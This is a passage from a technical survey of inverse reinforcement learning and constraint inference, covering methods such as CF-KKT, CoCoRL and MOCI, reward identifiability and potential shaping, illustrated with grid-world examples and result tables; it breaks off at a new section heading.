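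They compared CF-KKT with ICSDICE, which Quan, Xu and Liu (2024) introduced in *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation*. ICSDICE also looks for behaviour that earns more reward than the expert's, but it searches a second set of recordings, which may include violations. On four simulated mazes, the average overlap between the inferred and true obstacles was 0.71 for CF-KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap measures location better than size, because the test always marked the highest-scoring 15% of the map as the obstacle. Agents that planned with CF-KKT's maps spent 4% to 9% of their time inside real obstacles, compared with 14% to 21% for those that used ICSDICE's.

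The robot tests used about 50,000 expert transitions per task, and ICSDICE also used 200,000 from the second set. The table shows how many steps of a 1,000-step run broke the constraint. The last column is the probability that CF-KKT's network scores a random forbidden state higher than a random permitted one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Robot | Forbidden | ICSDICE violations | CF-KKT violations | CF-KKT ranking accuracy |
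|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | forward speed above 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 | 0.831 |
| Ant | fast joint movement | 82.3 | 15.3 | 0.616 |
| Hopper | large foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 0.602 |
| HalfCheetah | position below −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 | 0.993 |
| Walker | forward speed above 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 | 0.705 |

CF-KKT had fewer violations on every task and earned more reward on the second and third. The HalfCheetah result is weak evidence of an improvement, because both methods' violation counts varied by 50 or more between runs. The policies in these tests also learned from the second set of recordings, after it was filtered with the constraint, so only the constraint was learned without unsafe data.

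A low violation count is poor evidence that a network has found the real limit. The network ranked HalfCheetah's states almost perfectly, yet violations fell least on that task. On the Ant task with a joint limit, it ranked states only slightly better than chance but cut violations by 81%.

Both parts of the loss were necessary. With L_CF alone, the network rejected every transition in the second set, including the safe ones. With L_KKT alone, it usually permitted too much. CF-KKT also requires the gradient of the reward with respect to the state and action. When the team replaced the true reward with a network trained only to predict its value, violations on HalfCheetah rose to 133.5. Training the network to match the reward's gradient as well reduced them to 51.1.

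### States from which a crash is unavoidable

A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 10 metres from a wall, it will crash whatever the driver does, even though it is still on open road. A careful expert never gets into that state, so a constraint learner will tend to forbid it along with the wall. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, cite a proof that an ideal learner infers exactly the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. This set depends on the vehicle as well as the wall. A car with brakes twice as strong needs only 20 metres to stop from the same speed, so a constraint learned from one car can be too strict or too lenient for another.

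Yang and Sibai use the inferred set to train a control barrier function, B(x), which is positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones. At every state, some available action u must satisfy

Ḃ(x,u) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0

Here Ḃ is the rate at which B changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(B) = B, for example, B can fall at a rate of at most 2 when it equals 2, and it can't fall at all when it reaches zero. An agent whose actions always satisfy the inequality never leaves the safe set. If an ordinary controller proposes an action that violates the inequality, a safety filter can replace it with the closest action that doesn't.

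Their algorithm starts with a reference controller that pursues the task without regard to safety. It uses the current constraint to label the states this controller reaches, and trains B on the labels. It then runs the controller with B as a filter, and updates the constraint to separate the resulting states from the expert's. In tests on a point robot, a car, a pendulum and a quadrotor, the learned filters outperformed two earlier methods and came close to filters trained with the true labels. The test conditions favoured the algorithm, because the demonstrations came from the same kind of filter with known barrier functions. If an expert departs from the reference controller for reasons other than safety, the algorithm may forbid safe states.

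### What each method has to know

| Method | Reward | Dynamics | Form of the constraint | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ICRL | known | simulator | any the network can represent | produced during training |
| Multi-task game | known for each task | simulator | any the network can represent | produced during training |
| KKT with a solver | known, sometimes up to a few parameters | equations | known shape, such as boxes | not needed |
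| ICSDICE | recorded | recorded transitions | any the network can represent | may be in the second set of recordings |
| CF-KKT | known, including its slope | learned from demonstrations | any the network can represent | only imagined |
| Barrier functions | reference controller | equations | any the network can represent | simulated |

Most of these methods assume that the reward is known, and the next section covers what happens when it isn't.

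Knowing the form of the constraint can greatly reduce the data needed to infer it. Zhang and colleagues also tested the solver approach with learned dynamics, specifying that the constraint was a minimum position so that only its value had to be inferred. The solver estimated the limit at −2.98 from a single HalfCheetah trajectory, when the true value was −3. ICSDICE, given the same form and more data, estimated −1.23. On Ant, where the true limit was also −3, the solver estimated −2.05 and ICSDICE −3.99, so both were off by about 1. A single number is easy to read and to check against the environment, but the user has to know beforehand that the constraint concerns position. If the real limit were on speed, the solver could still return a position.

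## Inferring goals, preferences and constraints together

When an observer knows neither the reward nor the constraints, several explanations fit a detour almost equally well. Suppose an expert on the small grid goes up, right four times, and down. There may be a wall at (3,3), the expert may dislike that square, or the expert may have an errand at (3,4) on the way to the goal. The table gives the probability of this exact route under each explanation, using the route-level noise model with a penalty of 1 per step.

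| Explanation | Probability of the recorded route |
|---|---|
| Nothing special on the grid | 0.026 |
| Wall at (3,3) | 0.125 |
| Dislike: a penalty of 6 for entering (3,3) | 0.124 |
| Intermediate goal at (3,4) | 0.111 |

More varied trips would rule out the errand, because an expert with business at (3,4) wouldn't pass below the obstacle. They hardly help distinguish the wall from the dislike. After ten trips around the obstacle, the wall is still only 1.1 times as probable.

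The expert's equipment may also cause the detour. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers demonstrators who can use only some of the robot's actions, and the learner may not know which ones. If a joystick could move the robot right only in row 4, the expert would take the same detour on an empty grid.

Most constraint inference avoids the problem by assuming that the reward is known. Liu and colleagues explain that many combinations of reward and constraints fit the same demonstrations, and that fixing the reward narrows them down. Methods that drop this assumption need another. For example, *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) requires the user to list the features that belong to the task. It learns one overall reward, explains as much of it as possible with those features, and treats the remainder as the constraint.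 If the list for the small grid contains only the number of steps and the goal, the method treats a dislike of (3,3) as a constraint, just as it would a wall.

### Subgoals with local constraints

Park, Noseworthy and colleagues, in *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints Using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that an expert who holds some feature steady is obeying a constraint. Their method divides a single demonstration into stretches. As in Michini and How's method, each stretch has a subgoal, but it can also have a constraint that applies only there. The constraint keeps a feature f close to its average value f̂ over the stretch:

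|f − f̂| ≤ ζ

The user sets the tolerance ζ. The constraint either covers all the features that stayed steady or is empty. To find the stretches, the method uses Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws some of the unknowns at random while holding the others fixed:

1. For each step of the demonstration, redraw which stretch it belongs to, using Michini and How's prior and favouring stretches whose subgoal and constraint make the recorded action sensible.
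2. For each stretch, redraw the subgoal from the states the expert visited in it, and redraw whether the constraint is active.
3. Repeat many times and keep the combination that comes up most often.

The algorithm judges whether an action is sensible by planning a route to the subgoal without breaking the constraint. It can therefore explain a curved path with one subgoal and a constraint, whereas using subgoals alone would require many points along the curve.

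This method requires the geometry of the robot's surroundings in advance, so it finds rules about visible objects, not hidden walls. It can also infer a rule from a coincidence. On the small grid, the expert spends most of the recorded route exactly one row above the obstacle. If height above the obstacle is a feature, the method could infer that the expert has to stay at that height, although the expert only needs to avoid one square.

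In the first navigation test, the expert followed a semicircular wall at a steady distance. The method with constraints reproduced the path more closely than the version with subgoals alone, no matter how many subgoals either used. Maximum entropy IRL did much worse, whether it used a weighted sum of the same features or a neural network. Park and colleagues then trained the two subgoal methods on one winding passage and tested them on 1,000 random ones. The version with constraints again stayed closer to the correct path on average, even when the other version used 16 subgoals.

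In the manipulation test, a simulated robot arm had to slide a clamp along a pipe. Each method learned from one demonstration on a straight pipe and was then tested on four pipes, with 100 random starting positions per pipe. All the methods used the same program to plan the arm's motion.

| Successes out of 100 | Straight | 90° bend | 180° bend | Several bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward written by a person | 100 | 100 | 16 | 0 |
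| Maximum entropy IRL | 99 | 100 | 39 | 0 |
| Subgoals only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subgoals and constraints | 100 | 100 | 97–98 | 95–98 |

The hand-written reward also failed on the harder pipes, which suggests that "stay aligned with the pipe" is hard to express as a reward, and that learning from one demonstration was not the only problem. But the method's success owed a lot to the features the user chose. Two measured the clamp's distance from the pipe's centreline and its angle to the pipe, so the method only had to detect that both stayed steady. The learned constraints also worked on a real arm, which passed a clamp through a pipe with several bends.

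### Different preferences, shared constraints

Data from several people offer another way to separate a wall from a dislike. If people want different things but all avoid the same place, a shared constraint is a natural explanation. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues build on this idea in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, which introduces a method called MOCI. It takes an unlabelled pool of trips from K types of expert. Each type k has its own reward Rₖ and makes up a share πₖ of the pool, and all types obey the same constraints C. A trip ζ that respects C has probability

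P(ζ) = Σₖ πₖ exp(Rₖ(ζ)) / Zₖ(C)

where Zₖ(C) is the sum of exp(Rₖ) over the permitted trips. The algorithm alternates between sorting the trips and refitting the model:

1. For each trip, compute the probability that each type of expert produced it.
2. Refit each type's preferences with maximum entropy IRL, weighting the trips by these probabilities.
3. Update the shared constraints with Scobee and Sastry's greedy search and stopping threshold, scoring each unvisited square by how much forbidding it improves the fit to the whole pool.

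The main experiment used a 6-by-6 grid with grass, rocks, plain ground and impassable water. The data were ten trips by an expert who liked grass and ten by one who liked rocks. MOCI recovered both preferences and marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several open squares that neither expert had visited.

The learned preferences of both types also included a negative weight on water, so the method represented the avoidance of water as both a dislike and a prohibition. Shah and colleagues warn that with a low threshold, the algorithm can classify a square as a wall when the experts only disliked it. A dislike that everyone shares is the hardest to distinguish from a wall, because comparing the groups can't reveal it.

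On a 5-by-5 grid, MOCI's mean squared error in the constraint map was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for McPherson and colleagues' method and 0.36 for neural ICRL. If every square is marked 0 or 1, these errors correspond to about 0.7, 6 and 9 wrong squares out of 25. MOCI took more than twice as long as McPherson and colleagues' method but was about 13 times as fast as neural ICRL.

This improvement probably doesn't come from grouping the experts. In a separate test with 50 random datasets, Shah and colleagues compared two groups with a single group for everyone. The error was 0.023 with two groups and 0.027 with one, a small difference given how much the results varied between datasets. The two-group model also made each trip only about 3% more probable. One likely reason for the improvement is that the algorithm never forbids a square that anyone visited, so pooling varied trips removes false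 walls whether or not the algorithm sorts the trips correctly. The user also has to choose the number of groups, K, in advance, which is difficult with real data.

### Safety without knowing what anyone wanted

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, don't try to explain why the experts avoided anything. They assume only that every demonstrated behaviour is safe, and that each constraint limits the expected total of some cost, where the cost is a weighted sum of known features. A mixture of safe behaviours is then safe too. Suppose two policies have expected costs J₁ and J₂, both at most the limit ξ. An agent that follows the first with probability λ and the second otherwise has an expected cost of

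λJ₁ + (1 − λ)J₂ ≤ ξ

Their algorithm, CoCoRL, computes each demonstrated policy's feature counts and permits every policy whose counts are a weighted average of these. For a new task, it looks for the permitted policy with the highest reward. The safety guarantee holds even if the experts were inefficient. It is weaker when the counts are estimated from a limited number of recordings, because the chosen policy may then exceed a limit, though with high probability only by a small amount at most.

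Suppose one expert on the small grid detours along row 4 and another along row 2, and the features count visits to each square. CoCoRL permits both routes and any random choice between them. It rules out the straight route, but it also rules out a detour through (2,3), an open square that neither expert entered. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of policies is guaranteed to be safe, because every excluded policy violates some set of constraints that fits the demonstrations. CoCoRL therefore identifies a set of safe behaviours without establishing where the walls are.

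Demonstrations from more varied experts enlarge the permitted set. If the experts act optimally for rewards that are weighted sums of the features, and future tasks come from the same distribution of rewards, the expected loss compared with the best safe policy shrinks to zero as demonstrations accumulate. The number of demonstrations needed can grow quickly with the number of features.

In tests on 10-by-10 grids, the constraints limited how often the agent could visit ten of the squares. CoCoRL stayed within these limits, including when the goals were new or the agent's moves were more reliable than in training. Three versions of maximum entropy IRL exceeded the limits, even one that was given the experts' rewards and had to learn only a shared penalty.

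Results were similar at a simulated road junction. CoCoRL learned from cars turning left and right, then controlled a car going straight on. It drove safely, but needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. When its search found no permitted policy, it waited at the junction by default. The IRL cars usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances. They broke the rules much more often on the new task, which Lindner and colleagues attribute to a penalty that was no longer the right size.

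### Penalty or prohibition

These failures bear on a dispute about whether constraints need their own algorithms. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) argue in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that they don't. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning usually solves three nested problems to find a cost function c, a multiplier λ that weights the cost, and a policy that does well on the reward r − λc. But if the algorithm can scale c freely, λc is another cost function. This makes the multiplier redundant, leaving ordinary IRL with a known reward and a learned penalty.

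Hugessen and colleagues tested this on the five simulated robots from Liu, Luo and colleagues' benchmark. They modified maximum entropy IRL to discourage costs on states the expert had visited, estimate future reward and future cost with separate networks, and periodically reset part of the networks. Overall, this version earned more reward before its first violation than the benchmark's neural ICRL, and it broke the limit in fewer runs. However, the results varied widely between runs, and the two methods trained their policies with different algorithms. Hugessen and colleagues therefore conclude that IRL can compete with the specialised methods, but they don't claim it is always better.

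Yue et al. find that a penalty is easier to learn than a prohibition, with an upper bound on the number of samples needed that is lower by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², or 100 for a discount factor γ of 0.9. However, they object that a larger reward can outweigh the penalty in a new environment, whereas a prohibition applies regardless of the reward.

We can test both arguments on the small grid by changing its reward. Suppose there is no penalty per step, the only reward is for reaching the goal, and the discount factor is 0.9. The straight route collects 0.9³ = 73% of the goal reward and the detour 0.9⁵ = 59%. With a goal reward of 1, a penalty of 0.2 for entering (3,3) is enough to make the detour better. Now raise the goal reward and keep the penalty:

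| Goal reward | Straight route, with penalty | Detour | Agent with the penalty | Agent with the prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.59 | goes around | goes around |
| 2 | 1.28 | 1.18 | goes through (3,3) | goes around |
| 15 | 10.76 | 8.86 | goes through (3,3) | goes around |

The penalty fails once the goal reward exceeds 1.3. Yue et al. found the same pattern on four 7-by-7 grids after raising the goal reward from 1 to between 2 and 15 and making the agent's moves less reliable. The learned penalties led to unsafe policies, while policies that used the learned constraints stayed safe and collected about as much reward as the expert.

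However, Hugessen and colleagues would treat the learned function as a constraint in the new task and find a new multiplier for it, rather than reuse the penalty unchanged. On the small grid, the agent goes around the obstacle if the penalty is multiplied by more than 1.54 when the goal reward is 2, or by more than 11.5 when the reward is 15. The grid example therefore supports Yue et al. on how to use the learned penalty, but it doesn't refute the claim that ordinary IRL can learn it.

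Rescaling works here because the learned function is zero on every open square. If it also contains small false penalties, as the reward map for a single detour did, a larger multiplier magnifies them and may make the agent avoid open squares. A limit that allows some violations causes another problem. Suppose the original grid, with its penalty of 1 per step, has a rule that the expert may enter (3,3) on at most half of its trips. A perfectly rational expert goes straight half the time. An agent always goes straight if the penalty for entering the square is below 2, and never does if it is above 2. At exactly 2, the routes tie, so always going straight is still optimal even though it breaks the rule. If a second expert loses 2 per step, its routes tie at a penalty of 4, so no shared penalty explains both experts. Lindner and colleagues prove the general versions of both results.

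Learned prohibitions can also fail to transfer between environments. Yue et al.'s safety guarantee covers only actions that are forbidden in both environments. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that a learned constraint also depends on the dynamics of the system that supplied the data. This is why a constraint learned from one car could be too lenient for another in the earlier braking example.

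Raising the goal reward could also help an observer tell a wall from a dislike. In the discounted version of the grid, a perfectly rational expert whose dislike of (3,3) is worth 0.2 would walk through the square when the goal reward is 2, while an expert facing a wall would still go around it when the reward is 15.

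## What demonstrations cannot determine

Raising the goal reward can distinguish a wall from a state the expert dislikes because it changes the task. If the task stays the same, different rewards can produce exactly the same behaviour, and no number of demonstrations can distinguish them, so the reward is only partially identifiable. This is a problem for users who want to infer the expert's goal from the reward, but not for those who only want to reproduce the behaviour in the same environment.

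### Potential shaping

The best-known source of this ambiguity is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. In the definition that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use, a potential function Φ assigns any number to each state, except that it must be zero in terminal states, where the task ends. The shaped reward is

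R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, all the potentials along a route cancel except the first and last, so the total reward of every route between the same two states changes by the same amount.

For example, on the small grid without the obstacle, Φ could be minus the number of steps to G. A step towards G raises Φ by 1, so it now earns −1 + 1 = 0. A step away lowers Φ by 1, so it earns −1 − 1 = −2. In the last column of the table, Φ is instead minus the number of steps to (1,5), the top left corner.

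| Route from S to G | −1 per step | 0 towards G, −2 away from it | 0 towards (1,5), −2 away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | −4 | 0 | −8 |
| Any six-step route | −6 | −2 | −10 |

The straight route is ahead by 2 in every column, so a noisily rational expert behaves identically under all three rewards. But the rewards look very different when drawn as maps. The first is uniform, and G stands out only because the steps stop there. The second has a pattern across all the squares that leads to G, and the third has one that leads to a corner the expert doesn't want to visit.

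The columns agree only for routes that end at G. If the episode could time out elsewhere, an agent with the third reward would do better by staying near (1,5), where it could avoid most of the −2s. The requirement that Φ be zero in terminal states excludes such cases.

### One free number per state

With unlimited demonstrations, an observer could work out the expert's policy π exactly, at least in the states the expert visits. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, determined which rewards would still be possible. They assume a noisily rational expert, whose policy satisfies

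λ log π(a|s) = f(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s)

Here f is the reward, T gives the dynamics, λ is the amount of noise, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. V(s) is the value of state s, meaning what the expert can expect to collect from there on, including a bonus for varied behaviour. Solving for the reward gives

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The observer knows every term on the right-hand side except V. According to the theorem, any function v can replace V. Each choice of v yields exactly one reward, and an expert with that reward would follow the policy π and have value function v.

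The simplest choice is v = 0, which makes the reward of each action the logarithm of its probability. With a time limit, as here, the reward may also depend on the number of steps left. On the grid without the obstacle, the expert's first step is to the right 74% of the time, up 13% and down 13%, so the reward is −0.30 for going right and −2.04 for going up or down. An expert with this reward has no interest in G and likes moving right from S, but would produce the same recordings as one who is heading for G.

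Cao and colleagues also give a counting argument. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The action probabilities in each state add to 1, so the policy has only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, and n of the reward's numbers remain free. If the grid had no time limit and offered four actions in each of its 25 squares, the observer would have to infer 100 rewards from 75 independent probabilities, which would leave 25 numbers free, one per square.

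Any two of the remaining rewards differ by potential shaping. Skalse and colleagues prove the same for noise on single actions. Even more rewards are consistent with a perfectly rational expert, since the observer learns which action is best but not by how much, and the rewards of the other actions can be anything low enough. Mistakes are informative because their frequency indicates how much reward they lose, provided the observer has the right model of the noise. A perfectly rational expert also leaves much of the map unvisited. Rewards there can be almost anything, as long as they aren't so high that the expert should have gone to collect them.

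Assuming that the reward depends only on the state removes most of this freedom. For deterministic dynamics, Cao and colleagues prove that such a reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. Two states are linked if the expert can reach both in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. In the small grid, not all states are linked. If its squares are coloured like a chessboard, every step moves between a light square and a dark one. If we add 1 to the reward for entering light squares and subtract 1 for entering dark ones, the changes cancel on every route from S to G. A reward map could therefore show a chequered pattern that has no effect on behaviour. An action that lets the expert stand still would link the two colours and remove the pattern.

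### Observing the expert in a second task

An expert may choose an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads. To separate these two reasons, Cao and colleagues keep the reward the same and vary how much the expert gains from where an action leads, by observing experts with two discount rates or in environments with different dynamics. Both policies must then be consistent with the same reward. With n states and k actions, this gives n × k equations, one per state and action, for only 2n unknown values.

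Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that a computer can check. For each action a, write the matrices I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side, where I is the identity matrix, and stack the results for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

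rank of the stacked matrix = 2n − 1

The rank, which is the number of independent equations, would have to be 49 for the small grid. One value always stays free because adding a constant to every reward changes nothing.

They tested the condition on a 10-by-10 grid where moves sometimes went to a random neighbouring square. Two experts were enough to recover the reward up to a constant if they had the same discount rate but different amounts of randomness in their moves (20% and 40%), or the same environment but different discount rates. Agents that walked into the edge of this grid stayed where they were, so some moves did not change the colour of the square they were on. On the small grid, where every move changes the colour, neither pair of experts would remove the chequered pattern.

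In practice the policies and dynamics are estimates, and a full-rank matrix can be so close to losing rank that small errors in the policies cause large errors in the reward. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter test, which the two environments pass only if they differ by more than the estimation error.

Some rewards cannot be identified however many experts we observe. If the expert has no influence over part of the state, such as the weather, a bonus for sunny days can't affect the expert's behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward is never identifiable in such environments. One example is their model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies by chance, where the matrix used to test identifiability had rank 552 instead of the required 799. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, the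 three weights could be identified exactly. Readable features can therefore help identify a reward as well as interpret it, but only if they are the right ones.

Predicting an expert's behaviour in a new environment doesn't require fully identifying the reward. If observing an expert there wouldn't narrow down the reward any further, every reward consistent with the existing demonstrations leads to the right policy in that environment. In a grid with wind, demonstrations from four experts who faced different wind patterns were enough to predict behaviour under new patterns, although the learned reward didn't match the true one.

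Small changes in the environment can also make a prediction wrong. On the grid, "right" from (2,3) never leads to (2,4), so demonstrations contain no information about the reward for that transition. If the floor becomes slippery and the transition becomes possible, predictions begin to depend on whatever reward the algorithm assigned to it. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards may depend on the next state, we can choose any average rewards for the actions whose outcomes have changed, and some reward function will match those averages and still fit the demonstrations perfectly.

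### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer choose the environments in which a perfectly rational expert acts. They distinguish ambiguity in the reward's units, such as its scale, from ambiguity that a better experiment could resolve. If the observer can impose any dynamics, a small (logarithmic) number of experiments resolves everything but the units.

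Real experimenters have a limited set of options, such as a few floor surfaces or maze layouts. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for choosing among them when the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

1. Request demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until the estimate of the weights is reliable enough to guide the choice.
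2. For each environment, calculate how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to changes in each combination of weights. Behaviour that responds strongly is informative about that combination.
3. Request the next demonstration where it would add most to the information already collected, then re-estimate the weights and repeat from step 2.

After the warm-up in step 1, the bound on the loss in the worst available environment shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The number of available environments affects only the length of the warm-up. For environments outside the available set, the bound has an extra term for the parts of the reward that can't be learned in any available environment, and more demonstrations don't reduce this term.

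Villin and colleagues tested this on random environments with 20 states. The table shows the worst loss (times 100) over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. In the first column, the ten training environments all differed from each other to a similar degree, while in the second, some were near-duplicates and others were unusual.

| Method | Evenly different environments | Unevenly different environments |
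|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for choosing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Most of the improvement in the first column comes from using several environments. Actively choosing among them helps when many are redundant. In a test with 100 random mazes, active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of taking the mazes in turn with 100 demonstrations. The guarantee doesn't cover the variant without a warm-up. The version with a warm-up caught up with that variant after about 60 demonstrations.

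The method often chose mazes in which walls cut off every goal. An expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random if all the accessible squares are equally good, which shows that none of them is attractive in itself. On the small grid, closing off G would show that the bonus for row 4 is fictitious, since an expert who really received it would still head there.

### Keeping every reward that remains

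When no further environment is available, an algorithm can keep the whole feasible set, meaning all rewards that fit the data. Ng and Russell's inequalities defined such a set for a perfectly rational expert. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, criticise the usual practice of picking one reward from the set arbitrarily and treating it as the true one. They choose the answer with the smallest worst-case error over the feasible set, and report that error with it.

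In one example, an observer estimates how much more reward a simulated person gets from always steering right on a road than from always steering left. The true difference was 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the feasible rewards gave differences from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by 1.64. The range includes zero, so the feedback didn't establish which way of steering the person preferred, and fitting a single reward would have hidden that uncertainty.

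The robust choice may not be a good interpretation of the expert. Lazzati and Metelli show that when the task is to return a reward, the safest one can lie outside the feasible set. In that case it is a compromise that couldn't have produced the demonstrations.

Feasible sets also make it possible to learn a reward when nobody demonstrates the task well. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) ask the user to set a limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy. The algorithm keeps only the rewards that satisfy every limit. In one test, 20 portals offered shortcuts across a 20-by-20 grid, and each demonstrator knew about only one. Kim and colleagues used the learned reward to score the truly best behaviour, and measured how far it fell short of the highest possible score. As the number of demonstrators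 grew from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043, while for maximum entropy IRL it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. Maximum entropy IRL rewards what the demonstrators do often, and most of them walked past most of the portals.

The results depend on the declared limits, which exclude the true reward if they are too strict and exclude very little if they are too loose. A constant reward satisfies any limit, because it makes all behaviour equally good. To avoid returning a constant reward, the algorithm also needs a policy that the user believes is much worse than the demonstrators, and it picks the reward that separates the two most clearly.

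### When the model of the expert is wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that the observer correctly models how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. Some errors in that model do much more harm than others. If the observer assumes twice the real amount of noise, the inferred reward doubles, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The theorems also cover some departures from the assumed model. Rolland and colleagues extend their results to a broader class of noise models, and Villin and colleagues prove that misspecifying the expert adds an error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is.

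Assuming the wrong discount rate is more serious. Suppose the grid has no obstacle and the episode ends when the expert takes a prize. A prize worth 1 is at (1,5), two steps from S, and a prize worth 1.5 is at (5,5), six steps from S. An expert with a discount factor of 0.8 values them at 0.8 and 0.49, so it takes the nearer one. An observer who assumes the expert is patient concludes that the nearer prize is worth at least as much as the other. An agent that acts on this conclusion from (3,5), two steps from each prize, may take the smaller one, while the expert would take the larger.

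Skalse and Abate studied such errors systematically. For each standard model of the expert, they give necessary and sufficient conditions on how far the real expert may depart from it before the inferred reward becomes faulty. A user can apply these conditions to check whether a particular bias would make the reward faulty, but only if they already suspect that bias.

### Preferences and irrationality

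Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we can't learn an expert's biases along with their reward from observation alone. They describe the expert by a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy and captures the mistakes the expert tends to make. The observer sees only the resulting policy, and every reward is compatible with it because some planner leads from that reward to the observed behaviour.

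Take an expert who walks straight from S to G. The sensible explanation is that it wants to reach G and plans well. But the following pairs explain every step equally well:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner always walks to G regardless of the reward.
- Each action the expert takes earns 1 and all others earn 0, and the planner looks only one step ahead.
- The expert wants to stay away from G, and the planner always picks the worst plan.

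Observing the expert in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because an expert who always picks the worst plan for one reward acts the same in every environment as an expert who always picks the best plan for the opposite reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy an agent adopts, its regret (the reward it loses by not acting optimally) is at least half the largest regret possible under some reward compatible with the expert's behavior.

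Preferring simple explanations does not rule these out, even though they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each pair generates the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself. The first two explanations add only a few lines to the policy's program, so they are close to the simplest possible. The third is the sensible explanation with the signs of both the planner and the reward reversed, so its program is barely longer.

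They prove these steps for programming languages that can express the operations briefly. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a human is considerably longer than the contrived ones. In support, they point out that a sensible explanation must specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about which choices are irrational, so a description of someone's biases also contains information about whoever wrote it.

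The argument from reversed signs is the stronger part because it doesn't rely on the conjecture. However, it does require treating explanations as equally simple if their lengths differ by less than some constant. Under a standard simplicity prior, each additional bit halves an explanation's probability, so two minus signs could make the reversed explanation much less probable. But that difference would come from the choice of programming language, and the expert's behaviour gives no reason to prefer any particular language.

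Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of a solution, because people often agree about what others want and so must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. They call these normative assumptions and propose looking for a minimal set. They also mention a method that starts from a noisily rational planner and adapts it to a biased expert's behaviour. Noisy rationality is itself a normative assumption. So is a declared limit on how much reward a demonstrator loses. A strict enough limit excludes the expert who always picks the worst plan, but not the expert with zero reward, who never loses anything.

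### Reading a goal or a wall off the map

Shaping can make an open square look like an obstacle on a reward map. If Φ is −10 at (3,4) and zero everywhere else on the small grid, the shaped reward is −11 for entering (3,4) and +9 for leaving it. A map that colours each square by the reward for entering it will then show (3,4) as the darkest square, even though it is open and the expert may walk through it on every trip.

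A more reliable test is to add up the rewards for stepping into a square and back out, because shaping cancels on any round trip when there is no discounting. The round trip into (3,4) still has a total reward of −2, the same as for any other open square. If (3,3) carries a real penalty of 6, its round trip has a total of −8 under every shaped version of the reward. With discounting, we can instead compare routes that have the same start, end and number of steps. We can also simplify the reward before plotting it, or compare rewards using a distance that ignores shaping.

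Round trips can't locate the goal on this grid because the true reward is −1 for every step, wherever it leads. G differs from the other squares only in that the episode ends there, which the user told the algorithm in advance. If the task continues after the expert arrives, the goal should be the square with the highest reward for waiting. But with a discount factor of 0.9, shaping changes the reward for waiting in a square by a tenth of that square's potential, so the highest reward on the map may be at another square. A second discount rate or a second environment could resolve this ambiguity if the two tasks together meet Rolland and colleagues' condition.

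The round-trip test also can't make up for missing demonstrations. If the expert always takes the same detour along row 4, the fitted penalties at (2,3) and (4,3) pass the test, as does the one at (3,3), because they are real features of the learned reward. Even if the expert's trips vary, a large penalty at (3,3) marks a place to avoid only if the expert was trying to earn reward, which we have to assume.

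## Testing the result against the true task

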